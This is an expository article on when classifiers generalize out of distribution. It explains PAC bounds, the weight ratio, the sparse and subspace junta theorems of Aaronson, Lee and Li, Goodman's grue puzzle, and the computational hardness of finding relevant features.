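# When a classifier trained on one distribution works on another: overlap on the relevant features

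## Training distribution, test distribution and what it means for them to overlap

A classifier is a rule that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cat" or "dog". In supervised machine learning, an algorithm searches a large set of candidate rules for one that agrees with a collection of labeled examples. The training distribution is the probability distribution that produces those examples. The test distribution produces the inputs on which people later use the classifier. It often differs from the training distribution, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a bank takes a model fitted in one state and applies it in another. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization means low error on a test distribution that differs from the training distribution. Since the 1980s, learning theory has had a good account of why classifiers work when the two distributions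 are equal. It is much less obvious why they ever work when the distributions differ. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives one answer, with theorems that require the two distributions to resemble each other only in some respects.

Their example of the difficulty is a classifier that tells cats from dogs. Suppose that the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photo. One rule that fits these photos perfectly always gives the correct label. Another gives the correct label when the pixel is red and the opposite label when it is not. The two rules agree on every training photo, so no number of such photos can separate them, but the second is wrong on every test photo with a yellow pixel. In symbols, let x be 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat, and let y be 0 when the pixel is red and 1 when it is not. The first rule is x and the second is x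 XOR y, which equals 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1. In training y is always 0, and x XOR 0 equals x, so the training data give no reason to prefer the first rule, even though any person would choose it.

The puzzle is older than machine learning. The philosopher Nelson Goodman (1946), in *A Query on Confirmation*, imagined drawing a red marble from a bowl on each of 99 days, the last of them VE day. Call a marble S if someone draws it by VE day and it is red, or draws it later and it is not red. All 99 marbles are red, and all 99 are also S. By the formal theories of confirmation that Goodman was criticizing, the draws therefore support "the next marble will be red" and "the next marble will be S", which means not red, equally well. The better-known version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives it, concerns emeralds: a thing is "grue" if someone examines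 it before a time t and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. The date has the same part here as the pixel has in the photos. It takes one value in all the evidence and another in the cases to predict, and the odd hypothesis changes its verdict exactly there. Goodman remarked that the reference to time is inessential, and the pixel bears this out. (Calling "grue" an artificial compound does not settle the matter, because Goodman replied that a language with other basic words would make "green" the compound one.)

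D is the training distribution over inputs, and D′ is the test distribution. Each input has n features, such as the pixels of a photo or the age, occupation and other entries in a row of census data. For a set A of features, the marginal D_A is the joint distribution of the features in A, ignoring the rest. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs, or of feature values, that it can produce. If one particular pixel is yellow in every test photo and in no training photo, the supports of D and D′ have no photo in common, but the marginals on the other pixels, which show the animal, may still be identical.

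The training and test distributions can differ in two ways. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same, an assumption that *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) traces to Shimodaira in 2000. Under concept shift, the rule itself changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that sorts news articles into local and world news, where the correct label for the same article depends on where the newspaper is. In the most general set-up, which *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) adopts, each input x has a probability distribution over labels, so labels can be noisy or depend on hidden causes. A fixed labeling function f is the special case in which the label f(x) has probability 1 at each x. Most of the theorems about overlap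 assume this special case, with the same f in training and at test, which rules out concept shift.

The photos with the yellow pixel are a case of pure covariate shift, because the inputs change but the rule for labeling them doesn't. A classifier can still fit its training data perfectly and get every test photo wrong, so a stable labeling rule is not enough for the classifier to work on the test distribution. The training data also can't show that the rule is stable, because they contain no photo with a yellow pixel and would be exactly the same if the labels were reversed for such photos. The stability of the rule outside the training support is therefore an assumption.

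### The guarantee when the two distributions are equal

The classic result for equal training and test distributions comes from *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989). The paper begins with a small example that contains the main idea. Suppose a man has "medium build" if he weighs between 150 and 185 pounds and stands between 5'4" and 6'0". These limits form a rectangle on a chart of weight against height. A learner sees randomly drawn men, each correctly labeled, and returns the smallest rectangle that contains all the men of medium build in the sample.

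The learned rectangle always lies inside the true one, so mistakes occur only in the gap between them. Along each side of the true rectangle, we can mark off a strip just wide enough to have probability ε/4. If the sample includes at least one man in each strip, the learned rectangle reaches into all four, so the gap has probability at most ε. The chance that m draws all miss a given strip is at most (1 − ε/4)^m, and the chance that they miss at least one of the four falls below δ once m is at least (4/ε) ln(4/δ). For an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, 176 men are enough, whatever the distribution of heights and weights.

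Most classes of rules have no such convenient geometry, and the general theorem uses the VC dimension instead, after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. This is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2. For any two points there are intervals that contain both, either one or neither, but with three points no interval contains the outer two without the middle one. Rectangles aligned with the axes of a plane have VC dimension 4, and half-spaces in n dimensions have n + 1. If the class has VC dimension d and the truth belongs to it, the theorem requires a sample of

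m ≥ max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class that agrees with all m examples then has error at most ε. For the rectangles, with the same 10% error and 95% confidence, the formula gives a sample size of 2,248 men, while the direct argument gave 176. The bound is loose, but it applies to every class of finite VC dimension, apart from some measure-theoretic exceptions. When the VC dimension is infinite, no sample size works for all distributions.

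The error region of a candidate rule is the set of inputs on which it disagrees with the truth. Blumer and colleagues show that a large enough sample very probably contains at least one point from every error region of probability above ε. There may be infinitely many such regions, so they can't simply add up the chances of missing each one. They instead compare the sample, of size m, with a second sample of the same size. If the first sample missed a region of probability above ε, the second would probably have at least εm/2 points in it. If the two samples are pooled and split again at random, the chance that all of those points end up in the second half is at most 2^(−εm/2). The number of different ways the error regions can divide the 2m points grows only like a polynomial of degree d, so multiplying it by this chance gives a bound that approaches zero as m grows. Any rule that agrees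 with the whole of a large enough sample therefore very probably has an error region of probability at most ε.

The proof uses the equality of the two distributions when it infers that a region the sample missed contributes little error. The examples are drawn from the same distribution that is used to measure the error, so a region the sample is likely to miss adds little to it. If the test inputs come from D′, the missed region is still improbable under D, but it may have any probability under D′. Suppose that few men in the training sample weigh more than 180 pounds, and the learned rectangle stops there. In a test group of men who all weigh between 181 and 185 pounds, it will wrongly reject everyone of medium height. In the pixel example, the reversed rule is wrong on exactly the photos whose top-left pixel is not red. These photos have probability 0 under D and, if that pixel is yellow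 in every test photo, probability 1 under D′.

### Measuring overlap with the weight ratio

A standard measure of how much two distributions differ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between D(E) and D′(E) over all events E. It is 0 when the distributions are equal and 1 when their supports are disjoint. Test error can exceed training error by at most this distance, as you can see by taking E to be the set of inputs the classifier gets wrong. But more training examples don't reduce the distance, so if it is 0.4, the bound on test error never falls below 40%.

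A ratio does better. Aaronson and colleagues use one from Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner (2012), in *Domain adaptation*, a paper on whether a larger sample from the wrong distribution can stand in for a sample from the right one. The weight ratio is the smallest ratio of training probability to test probability over all events with test probability at least ε:

ρ(ε) = inf { D(E) / D′(E) : D′(E) ≥ ε }.

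Two distributions overlap, in this sense, when ρ(ε) is not close to 0, so that nothing likely at test time was vanishingly rare in training. This repairs the broken step, because if a rule has test error of at least ε, its error region has training probability of at least ρ(ε)·ε. A learner who wants test error below ε can therefore collect enough examples to bring training error below ρ(ε)·ε. In the medium-build problem, a weight ratio of 0.2 at ε = 0.1 raises the requirement about fivefold, from 176 men to 877. At a weight ratio of 0, the requirement is infinite.

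If a single binary feature equals 1 with probability 0.1 in training and 0.5 at test, the event "the feature is 1" has ratio 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the event "the feature is 0" has ratio 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The smaller ratio gives ρ(ε) = 0.2 for every ε up to 0.5. Above 0.5, only the certain event qualifies and ρ is 1, but a guarantee that allows that much error is of little use. If the two distributions are swapped, the worst event is "the feature is 0", with ratio 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The total variation distance is 0.4 in both directions, but the weight ratio is lower, indicating worse overlap, when training underrepresents a common test value than when it overrepresents a rare one.

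The threshold ε allows for small gaps in the overlap. Suppose 2% of test inputs are of a kind that never occurs in training, and the other 98% are distributed as in training. The weight ratio is then 0 at ε = 0.02. It is at least 0.51 at ε = 0.04, because any event of that size must include some familiar inputs, and at least 0.81 at ε = 0.1. The gap therefore barely affects the guarantee for a learner that tolerates 10% error, but a learner that needs 1% error gets no guarantee.

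The marginal over several features is a joint distribution of those features, so checking them one at a time can miss a lack of overlap. Suppose two binary features are each 1 half the time, both in training and at test, but are always equal in training and always opposite at test. Then ρ is 1 for either feature alone but 0 for the pair, because none of the combinations that occur at test occur in training.

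In the pixel case, if every test photo has a yellow top-left pixel, the event "the top-left pixel is yellow" has probability 0 in training and 1 in testing. On the whole input, ρ(ε) is 0 for every ε and the total variation distance is 1, so the two distributions are as far apart as possible by both measures. But ρ can be 1 on the other pixels, which show the animal. A person comparing the two sets of photos would judge them by those pixels and expect a cat detector to still work on the test photos.

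Overlap on the whole input fails quite generally, not just for photos with one odd pixel. It fails whenever the input includes its date, because people use a classifier after they train it, so the test dates never occur in training. Moderate shifts in many features can also combine into a large one. Suppose there are 20 independent features, far fewer than a photograph has, each equal to 1 with probability 0.1 in training and 0.5 at test. For each feature alone, ρ is 0.2, which extra data could make up for. But the event "at least seven of the 20 are 1" has probability of about 94% at test and about 0.24% in training, so on all 20 together ρ is at most about 1/400, even for very large ε.

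A guarantee that requires overlap on the whole input would thus cover almost none of the cases in which classifiers do carry over to new data. A useful guarantee must require overlap on only some features. These include the features that determine the label, but overlap on those alone is not enough. In the pixel case, the animal's features overlap perfectly, yet a learner that happened to choose the reversed rule would still get every yellow-pixel photo wrong. Aaronson and colleagues therefore also require overlap on the features that the learned classifier uses.

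## The guarantee for classifiers that use few features

A sparse hypothesis is a classifier that depends on at most k of the n input features. If each loan applicant's file has 10,000 entries and a lender's rule depends only on income, debt and years in the current job, the rule is 3-sparse. Aaronson and colleagues write Feat(h) for the set of features on which a classifier h depends. Their theorems concern the union of two such sets,

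A = Feat(f) ∪ Feat(h),

where f is the true labeling rule and h is the learned classifier. If both are k-sparse, A has at most 2k members. For 3-sparse rules on the loan files, that is at most six entries, and the other 9,994 may change between training and test in any way at all.

Their starting point, Theorem 2, makes no use of features. It is the classic guarantee of Blumer and colleagues with ε·ρ(ε) in place of ε. For a class of rules with VC dimension d that contains f, and a constant C, a sample of size

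m ≥ C · d/(ε·ρ(ε)) · log( 1/(δ·ε·ρ(ε)) )

is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class that fits the sample then has test error of at most ε. Here ρ(ε) is the weight ratio on the whole input, so the theorem is of no use in the pixel example, where that ratio is 0. Theorems 3 and 4 need overlap only on A.

### Why only the features in A matter

Theorem 3 covers every test distribution D′ that has the same marginal on A as the training distribution D. Let E be the set of inputs on which h and f disagree. Neither h nor f depends on any feature outside A, so the values of the features in A determine whether an input belongs to E. The marginal on A therefore determines the probability of E, which is the error of h. Since D and D′ have the same marginal on A, h has exactly the same error under D′ as under D.

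For example, f = x₁ and h = x₁ AND x₂ disagree only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. If 0.5% of training inputs have that combination, and the pair (x₁, x₂) has the same joint distribution in the test data, then h has a test error of 0.5%, however the other 9,998 features are distributed.

It remains to show that h has low error on the training distribution, and the classic theorem does this once we know the VC dimension of all the k-sparse rules together. These rules form a union of smaller classes, one for each choice of k features, and there are at most n^k choices. Aaronson and colleagues show that a union of M classes, each with VC dimension at most d, has VC dimension at most 4d + 10 ln M. To see why, suppose the union can label N points in all 2^N ways. At least one of the M classes must then supply 2^N/M of those labelings. But by Sauer's lemma, a standard result, a class of VC dimension d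 can label N points in a number of ways that grows only polynomially in N, so N can't be large. With M = n^k, the bound is 4d + 10k ln n, and the sample size becomes

m ≥ C · (d + k log n)/ε · log( 1/(δε) ).

Theorem 4 assumes overlap instead of equal marginals. If the weight ratio on A is at least r, rε replaces ε throughout the formula, as ε·ρ(ε) does in Theorem 2.

The formula depends on D′ only through r. A learner can draw one sample and choose any k-sparse rule that fits it, and the guarantee covers every test distribution that overlaps enough with D on A. Because A includes Feat(h), two rules that fit the same sample may have guarantees for different test distributions.

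### What the search over features costs

For binary features, a simple count gives actual numbers in place of the constant C. The set H of candidate rules is then finite. A rule with training error above ε agrees with m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any of the |H| rules is this bad and still fits the sample is therefore at most |H|·e^(−εm). This equals δ when

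m = ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / ε.

With 10,000 features and k = 3, there are about 1.67 × 10¹¹ ways to choose three features. Three binary features have eight combinations of values, so each choice allows 2⁸ = 256 rules. |H| is therefore about 4.3 × 10¹³, but its natural logarithm is only 31.4. For ε = δ = 0.01, about 3,600 examples are enough. If the weight ratio on A is only 0.1, error on the training distribution has to be below 0.001, which raises the number of examples to about 36,000.

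Adding irrelevant features only slightly increases the number of examples needed. Going from 10,000 features to a million raises it from 3,600 to about 5,000. (The general formula, with the union bound and the constants that Blumer and colleagues give, is much looser and requires more than 2.5 million examples for the same problem.) The number grows much faster with relevant features, because there are 2^(2^k) different rules on k binary features. The count gives about 79,000 examples at k = 10 and about 73 million at k = 20. A learner can avoid this growth by considering a narrower class, such as half-spaces on k features, which have VC dimension k + 1.

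Overlap also becomes harder to achieve as A grows, because moderate shifts in several features combine. Suppose that every feature in A independently equals 1 with probability 0.1 in training and 0.5 at test. If h uses the same three features as f, the worst event is "all three are 1", with a ratio of 0.2³ = 0.008, and the learner needs about 450,000 examples. If h instead uses three other features that shift in the same way, A has six members and the worst ratio falls to 0.2⁶ = 0.000064. The learner then needs about 56 million examples, although each feature alone still has a ratio of 0.2.

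### Frozen and duplicated features

The reversed rule in the pixel example shows why A must include the features of h. In that example, f = x₁ and h = x₁ XOR x₂, where x₂ is a frozen feature that is 0 throughout training and 1 at test. Theorem 3 gives no guarantee for h on this test distribution, because A includes x₂ and the training and test marginals on x₂ do not overlap.

However, a learner can still choose h under the theorem. h depends on two features, so it is a candidate when k = 2 but not when k = 1. It fits the data as well as x₁ does, but its guarantee covers only test distributions in which x₂ is almost always 0.

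A learner that doesn't know the right k can choose the sparsest rule that fits. If it may consider every function of the chosen features, that rule never depends on a frozen feature. To see this, take any rule that fits the sample and depends on a frozen feature, and replace that feature with its constant value. The result fits the sample equally well and uses one feature fewer. Aaronson and colleagues treat Goodman's emeralds the same way. In their version, an input consists of the time and whether the stone is an emerald or a sapphire. "Green" depends only on the kind of stone, while "grue" also depends on the time, so a preference for sparse rules selects "green". This answer takes the list of features as given. (For cases where the relevant quantity is a mixture of many features, they prove parallel theorems about subspace juntas, which depend only on a low-dimensional projection of the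 input.)

Sparsity can't help when two features always agree in training. Suppose a photographer takes every dog photo indoors and every cat photo outdoors. Let x₁ be 1 for a dog and x₂ be 1 for an indoor scene. The rules x₁ and x₂ each use one feature, and both fit any number of these photos. At test time, x₂ is wrong about every outdoor dog and indoor cat. These combinations never occur in training, so the joint marginal doesn't overlap, even if each feature alone does. Theorem 4 therefore gives a guarantee for x₁, where A contains only x₁, but not for x₂, where A contains both features. The learner can't tell from the training data which rule has the guarantee.

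A better algorithm would not remove this difficulty. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) proves this in a related setting. The learner there chooses a feature map, such as a projection onto a few of the input's coordinates, and then labels each test point using the labels of the training points nearest to it after the projection. The paper assumes that at least one available map has three properties. It keeps all the information needed to classify the training distribution as well as possible, it brings every test point close to some training point, and it gives the same best label to training and test points that end up close together. With training data, the learner can check only the first property. If every map that passes this check also has the other two properties, there is a learning rule whose test error approaches the best possible as the sample grows.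 If some map passes without having both, as the projection onto x₂ does in the photo example, any learner that succeeds on the given pair of distributions fails on another pair whose training distribution is almost identical. For arbitrarily large samples, its error on that other pair exceeds the best possible by more than 25 percentage points with probability at least 1/4.

Now suppose the animal and the scene are mismatched in 1% of training photos and half of test photos, with outdoor dogs as common as indoor cats. The weight ratio on the pair is then 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. For 10,000 binary features and k = 3, the earlier count gives about 180,000 photos, of which about 1,800 are mismatched. If every label is correct, a rule that relies on the scene can't fit those mismatched photos.

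### Noisy labels

In practice, labels contain errors, and often no rule in the class fits them all. Theorem 9 covers this agnostic case, in which training and test labels may be arbitrary. Let opt be the lowest training error that any k-sparse rule can achieve. Let f* be the k-sparse rule with the lowest sum of training and test error, and let λ be that sum. The set A is now Feat(h) ∪ Feat(f*), and h is a rule with the fewest mistakes on the sample. If the weight ratio on A is at least r and the sample size is at least

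C · (d + k log n + log(1/δ)) / (r²ε²),

then with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error of h ≤ (opt + λ)/r + ε.

The proof compares h with f*. At test, h can be wrong only where f* is wrong or where the two rules disagree. In training, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the probability of disagreement is at most the sum of their training errors. With a sample of the stated size, the training error of h is at most opt + rε. Whether the rules disagree depends only on A, so the probability of disagreement at test is either below ε or at most 1/r times its training probability. Adding the test error of f* gives the bound.

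If some k-sparse rule labels every input correctly, opt and λ are both 0, and the test error is again at most ε. With noisy labels, the bound can be far above the true error even when the training and test distributions are the same. Suppose a random 10% of labels are wrong both in training and at test. Then opt is 0.1 and λ is 0.2, so the bound is 30% plus ε, although h's true error is close to 10%. With the same noise and a weight ratio of 0.3, the bound reaches 100%.

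λ hides an assumption that training data can't confirm, because it includes the test error of f*. A small λ means that a single sparse rule works on both distributions, which is largely what a user hopes to find out. Concept shift can make λ large. Suppose that the correct label really does reverse for photos with a yellow top-left pixel, and that every test photo has one. With k = 1, any rule that is right about all the training photos is wrong about all the test photos, and λ is 1. With k = 2, the rule x XOR y is right about both sets and λ is 0, but A now contains the pixel, on which there is no overlap. In neither case is there a useful guarantee.

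Noise also removes the protection that rare exceptions gave in the photo example. Suppose that x₁, a feature of the animal, matches the label 90% of the time in training and at test. The scene, x₂, matches it 95% of the time in training but only half the time at test, and the two features err independently. A learner with unlimited data will choose x₂, because its training error is 5% while that of x₁ is 10%, and will then have a test error of 50%. The two features differ on 14% of training photos and 50% of test photos, so the weight ratio r is 0.28, which is not especially low. With opt = 0.05 and λ = 0.2, Theorem 9 gives a bound of 0.25/0.28, or about 89%. More data can't lower the bound, because x₂ is the better rule on the training distribution. Enough data can make up for any r above 0 when labels are perfect, but with noisy labels opt + λ must also be small compared with r.

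### Comparison with the discrepancy bound

The best-known earlier bound for different training and test distributions comes from Ben-David and colleagues, in papers of 2006 and 2010. In the same notation, it is

test error of h ≤ training error of h + disc + λ.

The discrepancy, disc, is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in the class, between the probability that the two rules disagree under D and the probability that they disagree under D′. The proof compares h with f* as before, but it bounds the test disagreement by adding disc to the training disagreement, instead of dividing the training disagreement by r as Theorem 9 does.

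In the pixel example, the rules x and x XOR y never disagree in training and always disagree at test, so the discrepancy is 1 and the bound is at least 100% for every classifier, including the correct one. Allowing only single-feature rules doesn't help, because the rule "the pixel is yellow" and the rule that always returns 0 agree on every training photo and disagree on every test photo, so the discrepancy is still 1. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that the condition is too strong for most cases of practical interest, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues make the same complaint about bounds that use ratios of densities on the whole input. The discrepancy depends on the worst pair of rules in the class, even if nobody would use them, whereas Theorem 4 depends only on the rule the learner chose and the true one.

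But the discrepancy bound isn't always worse. In the example of the noisy animal feature and the misleading scene, if nothing else changes, the discrepancy is 0.50 − 0.14 = 0.36. The bound is then 0.05 + 0.36 + 0.2 = 0.61, much closer to the true error of 0.50 than the 0.89 from Theorem 9. The two ideas can also be combined by replacing disc with the total variation distance between the marginals on A, since the disagreement between h and f* depends only on A. In this example the result is again 0.61, but it would stay the same however much the irrelevant pixels changed.

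### If nobody knows the relevant features

Aaronson and colleagues argue that the learner doesn't need to know Feat(f), the features on which these theorems require overlap. This matters because people train classifiers when they don't know f. The guarantee applies simultaneously to every k-sparse rule that fits the sample, so the learner can choose h from the data alone, and h will work wherever the overlap condition holds.

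That answers the objection for learning, but a user may also want to know in advance whether h will work. She can list the features of h and, given some test inputs, compare their distribution with the training data. She doesn't know which features f uses, but she could try to check every possibility. In the loan example, that means combining the three features of h with every possible set of three others, about 1.7 × 10¹¹ sets. The check would also fail if even one feature was constant in training but varies at test, because the training data can't show that f doesn't depend on it. She needs outside knowledge, for example that the color of a corner pixel doesn't determine an animal's species. The theorems explain why a classifier carries over when it does, but they don't give the user a test to run beforehand.

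### Finding the relevant features

The theorems also assume that the learner can find a sparse rule that fits, which may take too long. Computer scientists call a function that depends on at most k of n binary features a k-junta. About 2^k log n random examples are enough to learn one, but the simple method takes time of order n^k, according to *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026). This method checks, for each set of k features, whether any two examples agree on those features but have different labels. A set with no such conflict gives a rule that fits the examples. With 10,000 features and k = 3, a computer can check all 1.67 × 10¹¹ sets. With k = 6, about 9,800 examples are still enough for 1% error with 99% confidence, but there are about 1.4 × 10²¹ sets to check.

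The shortcut of choosing features that correlate with the label fails when the label is the XOR of k independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Any k − 1 of them are together independent of the label, so a search that adds one feature at a time finds no improvement until it has all k. An algorithm designed for XORs could find the rule by solving linear equations, but a general method must also handle other rules. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes identifying the relevant variables as the chief obstacle to fast algorithms.

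Faster methods exist when the inputs are uniformly distributed, so that every combination of feature values is equally likely. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) gives running times of about n^(0.7k) for an algorithm from 2004 and n^(0.6k) for a later one by Gregory Valiant. The exponent in Valiant's algorithm is ωk/4, where n^ω is the time needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices (*A Faster Algorithm Enumerating Relevant Features over Finite Fields*, 2019). *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists an AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI in October 2026, that ω is at most 2.25. This lowers the exponent from about 0.6k to about 0.56k. Because ω cannot be less than 2, this algorithm's exponent cannot fall below k/2.

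For arbitrary input distributions, the best known method is still to try every set of k features. Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, gives strong evidence that no algorithm does much better in general. The argument assumes that a problem called learning with errors is hard. In this problem, someone receives a list of linear equations and has to tell whether they are random or share a secret solution that small errors obscure. Much of modern cryptography depends on its difficulty. If no algorithm solves it in time 2^(o(n)), where n is now the number of unknowns in the equations, then no algorithm can learn juntas with k = log N on N features in time

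N^(o(log N/(log log N)²)).

Trying every set takes N^(O(log N)) time, so the exponent can be improved by at most a factor of roughly (log log N)². Under a milder version of the assumption, Vardi still rules out polynomial-time learning for k = log N. Hardness assumptions sometimes turn out to be false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts how OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, an assumption about logical formulas, in October 2026. Many other hardness results depended on that hypothesis, but Vardi's don't use it.

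These lower bounds hold even if the learner may return a rule that is not a junta. In practice, people often train large models that use every feature, without searching for a sparse rule. Such a model may do well on the training distribution, but if it depends on all n features, then A is the whole input and the theorems again require overlap on all n features.

Aaronson and colleagues make no claim about running time, and they list explicit algorithms for finding the relevant subspace as an open problem. Their experiment with census data uses a standard heuristic that penalizes the size of a linear model's coefficients and sets many of them to 0. For any fixed k, trying every set takes polynomial time, so Vardi's results concern values of k that grow with the number of features. Many rules are much easier to learn than the worst case. If the label never changes from 1 to 0 when a feature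 changes from 0 to 1, every relevant feature correlates with the label under uniform inputs, so a learner can find these features one at a time.

The search is also easy if the learner can choose inputs and ask for their labels. It can take two inputs with different labels and change one into the other in stages, each time halving the set of features that could have changed the label. With 10,000 features, about 14 questions are enough to find one relevant feature. The learner could also ask for the label of a dog photo with a yellow pixel, which would rule out either x or x XOR y.

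## What counts as a feature: coordinates, directions and learned representations

The sparse theorems favor rules that use few features, but how many features a rule uses depends on how the inputs are represented. Goodman raised this objection against appeals to simplicity in general. Let "grue" mean green if examined before time t and blue otherwise, and let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t and green otherwise. People whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention t to define "green", which for them means grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. A common reply, which goes back to Rudolf Carnap in 1947, is that only predicates whose definitions mention no particular time or place can support predictions. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the two languages are symmetrical, so this rule excludes "grue" in one and "green" in the other.

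The same translation works on the cat and dog photos. Let x be the animal and y the corner pixel, and replace x with a new feature z = x XOR y. The pair (z, y) contains the same information as (x, y), because x = z XOR y. But the correct rule now depends on both z and y, while the reversed rule depends only on z. A learner that prefers sparse rules will choose z and get every photo with a yellow pixel wrong. The theorems are still true of the new features, but they no longer help, because A contains the frozen pixel y whatever the learner chooses, and the overlap condition fails even for the correct rule.

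Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. Scott Aaronson gave a different reply in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), arguing that changing the basic vocabulary usually lengthens descriptions by a limited factor, so it matters less as learning problems grow. He accepted that vocabulary could still decide the emerald case, and thought the remaining puzzle was more about the world than about language. But his reply is about the length of descriptions, and a change of vocabulary can remove overlap while adding little length. In the photo example, the translation adds only one feature to the correct rule, but that feature is frozen, so the guarantee no longer holds.

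Aaronson and colleagues answer Goodman by assuming that experience comes already divided into "distinguished features", such as visual and auditory channels. That assumption is plausible for a census table, where someone chose columns like age and occupation because they mean something. Even there, the number of features depends on the encoding. The 29 features in their census data become 711 columns when each occupation, birthplace and so on gets its own yes-or-no column.

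For photos, the assumption is much less helpful. A photo's given features are its pixels, and no single pixel shows whether the photo contains a cat. A color photo of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and if the cat moves a little to the left, different numbers describe its ears. A rule that recognizes cats therefore depends on almost all of them, so A is almost the whole photo. The red-pixel example avoids this difficulty by treating "cat or dog" as a feature of the input, but the classifier has to work that out from the pixels.

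### From coordinates to directions

Some rules depend on every coordinate, but in a simple way. The rule "the average brightness is above one half" uses all the pixels of a photo, but only through a single number. Aaronson and colleagues call a rule f a k-subspace junta if

f(x) = g(Wx),

where W is a matrix with k rows and n columns, and g turns the resulting k numbers into a label. Each row of W is a direction in the space of inputs. A k-sparse rule is the special case in which each row picks out one coordinate.

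Rotating the axes can change the number of coordinates a rule uses, but not the number of directions it depends on. For example, if we turn the axes of the plane by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₂ − x₁)/√2. Then x₁ = (u − v)/√2, so the rule "x₁ > 0" becomes "u > v". The rule now uses both coordinates but still depends on only one direction, that of increasing u − v. In n dimensions, a typical rotation makes the same rule depend on all n coordinates. This matters for neural networks, whose first layer often applies an arbitrary linear transformation to the input.

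Theorems 5 and 6 are the counterparts of Theorems 3 and 4. If f(x) = g\*(W\*x) and h(x) = g(Wx), then A is now the subspace that the rows of W and W\* span together, with at most 2k dimensions. Projecting an input onto A changes neither Wx nor W\*x, so the projection determines whether h and f agree. Theorem 5 says that if the projections of the training and test inputs onto A have the same distribution, h has the same error on both. Theorem 6 needs only a weight ratio of at least r between the projected distributions, and a sample of size

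m ≥ C · VC(F)/(rε) · log( 1/(δrε) ),

where VC(F) is the VC dimension of the class F of subspace juntas that the learner considers. For noisy labels, Theorem 10 gives the same bound on test error as Theorem 9, from a sample of size C · (VC(F) + log(1/δ))/(r²ε²).

This extends the guarantee to cases that sparse rules can't cover. Suppose that f and h both depend only on average brightness, and that the test photos show different scenes from the training photos but have the same distribution of average brightness. Then h has the same error on the test photos as in training, even if the training and test distributions don't overlap on the individual pixels.

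But counting directions is a weaker answer to Goodman than counting coordinates. For binary x and y, the reversed rule x XOR y equals 1 exactly when x + y = 1, so it depends on a single direction. The correct rule x also depends on a single direction, so preferring rules that use fewer directions doesn't favor either one.

Restricting g to a single threshold would exclude the reversed rule, but a milder form of the problem remains. Let s be a score between −1 and 1 that is positive for dogs, and let the pixel y be 0 throughout training and 1 at test. The rule "s + cy > 0" fits the training data perfectly for every value of c, but with c = 1 it calls every test photo a dog. With sparse rules, a learner could avoid this by choosing the rule with the fewest features, but here all the candidates are equally simple because each uses one direction.

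The same example shows that the overlap condition can be stricter than necessary. If c = 0.01 and s is uniformly distributed, the rule is wrong on only 0.5% of test photos, those with a score between −0.01 and 0. But Theorem 6 gives no guarantee for this rule, because A is the whole plane of s and y, and there is no overlap on y. A learner that estimates a direction from data will rarely find exactly the right one, so A will usually include some direction that f doesn't use, however small the error.

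### Why few directions are not enough

The sample size in Theorem 6 is finite only if VC(F) is finite. For sparse rules, Aaronson and colleagues bounded the VC dimension by counting the ways to choose k features. This counting doesn't work for directions, because there are infinitely many of them. They also show, in Claim 1, that a simple g does not always give a simple class F.

Let g be the square wave on the line with g(s) = 1 if the whole-number part of s is odd and 0 if it is even. The class that contains only g has VC dimension 0, because a single function can't give a point two different labels. The class F of all rules g(w · x), where w is a unit vector in a space of at least two dimensions, has infinite VC dimension.

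The proof stores the labels in the binary digits of one number. Place three points on the first axis, at distances 2, 4 and 8 from the origin, and suppose we want to give them the labels 1, 0 and 1. Read the labels as the binary fraction 0.101, which is 0.625, and choose a w whose first coordinate is 0.625. Then w · x is 1.25, 2.5 and 5 for the three points. The whole-number parts are 1, 2 and 5, which are odd, even and odd, as required. Each doubling of the distance moves the next digit to the place just before the binary point, where it decides whether the whole number is odd. The same method works for any labels and any number of points. (The second dimension is there so that w can have length 1 whatever its first coordinate is.)

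A learner with this class can fit any labels on such points, so fitting them is no evidence that the rule is right elsewhere. This is true even when the training and test distributions are equal, so no amount of overlap would help. Aaronson and colleagues mention a known construction of a two-layer neural network with the same defect, whose first layer has just two units, each with a smooth, bounded and steadily increasing response function.

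Their repair is to restrict g to a fixed logical combination of t polynomial inequalities of degree at most ℓ. This excludes the square wave, which switches infinitely often. It still allows half-spaces and networks built from rectified linear units, a standard component that returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Theorem 8 shows that the class F then has

VC dimension ≤ 2 · ( kn + t · (k+ℓ choose ℓ) ) · log₂( 12t(ℓ + 1) ).

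The first factor in brackets is the number of adjustable parameters, which are the kn entries in W and the coefficients of t polynomials in k variables. Each polynomial expression is also a polynomial in these parameters, of degree at most ℓ + 1, and a standard theorem uses the number of parameters to bound the VC dimension. For one quadratic inequality in three directions, with 10,000 features, the bound is about 310,000. A general bound for quadratic inequalities in all 10,000 features (their Theorem 7) is more than a billion.

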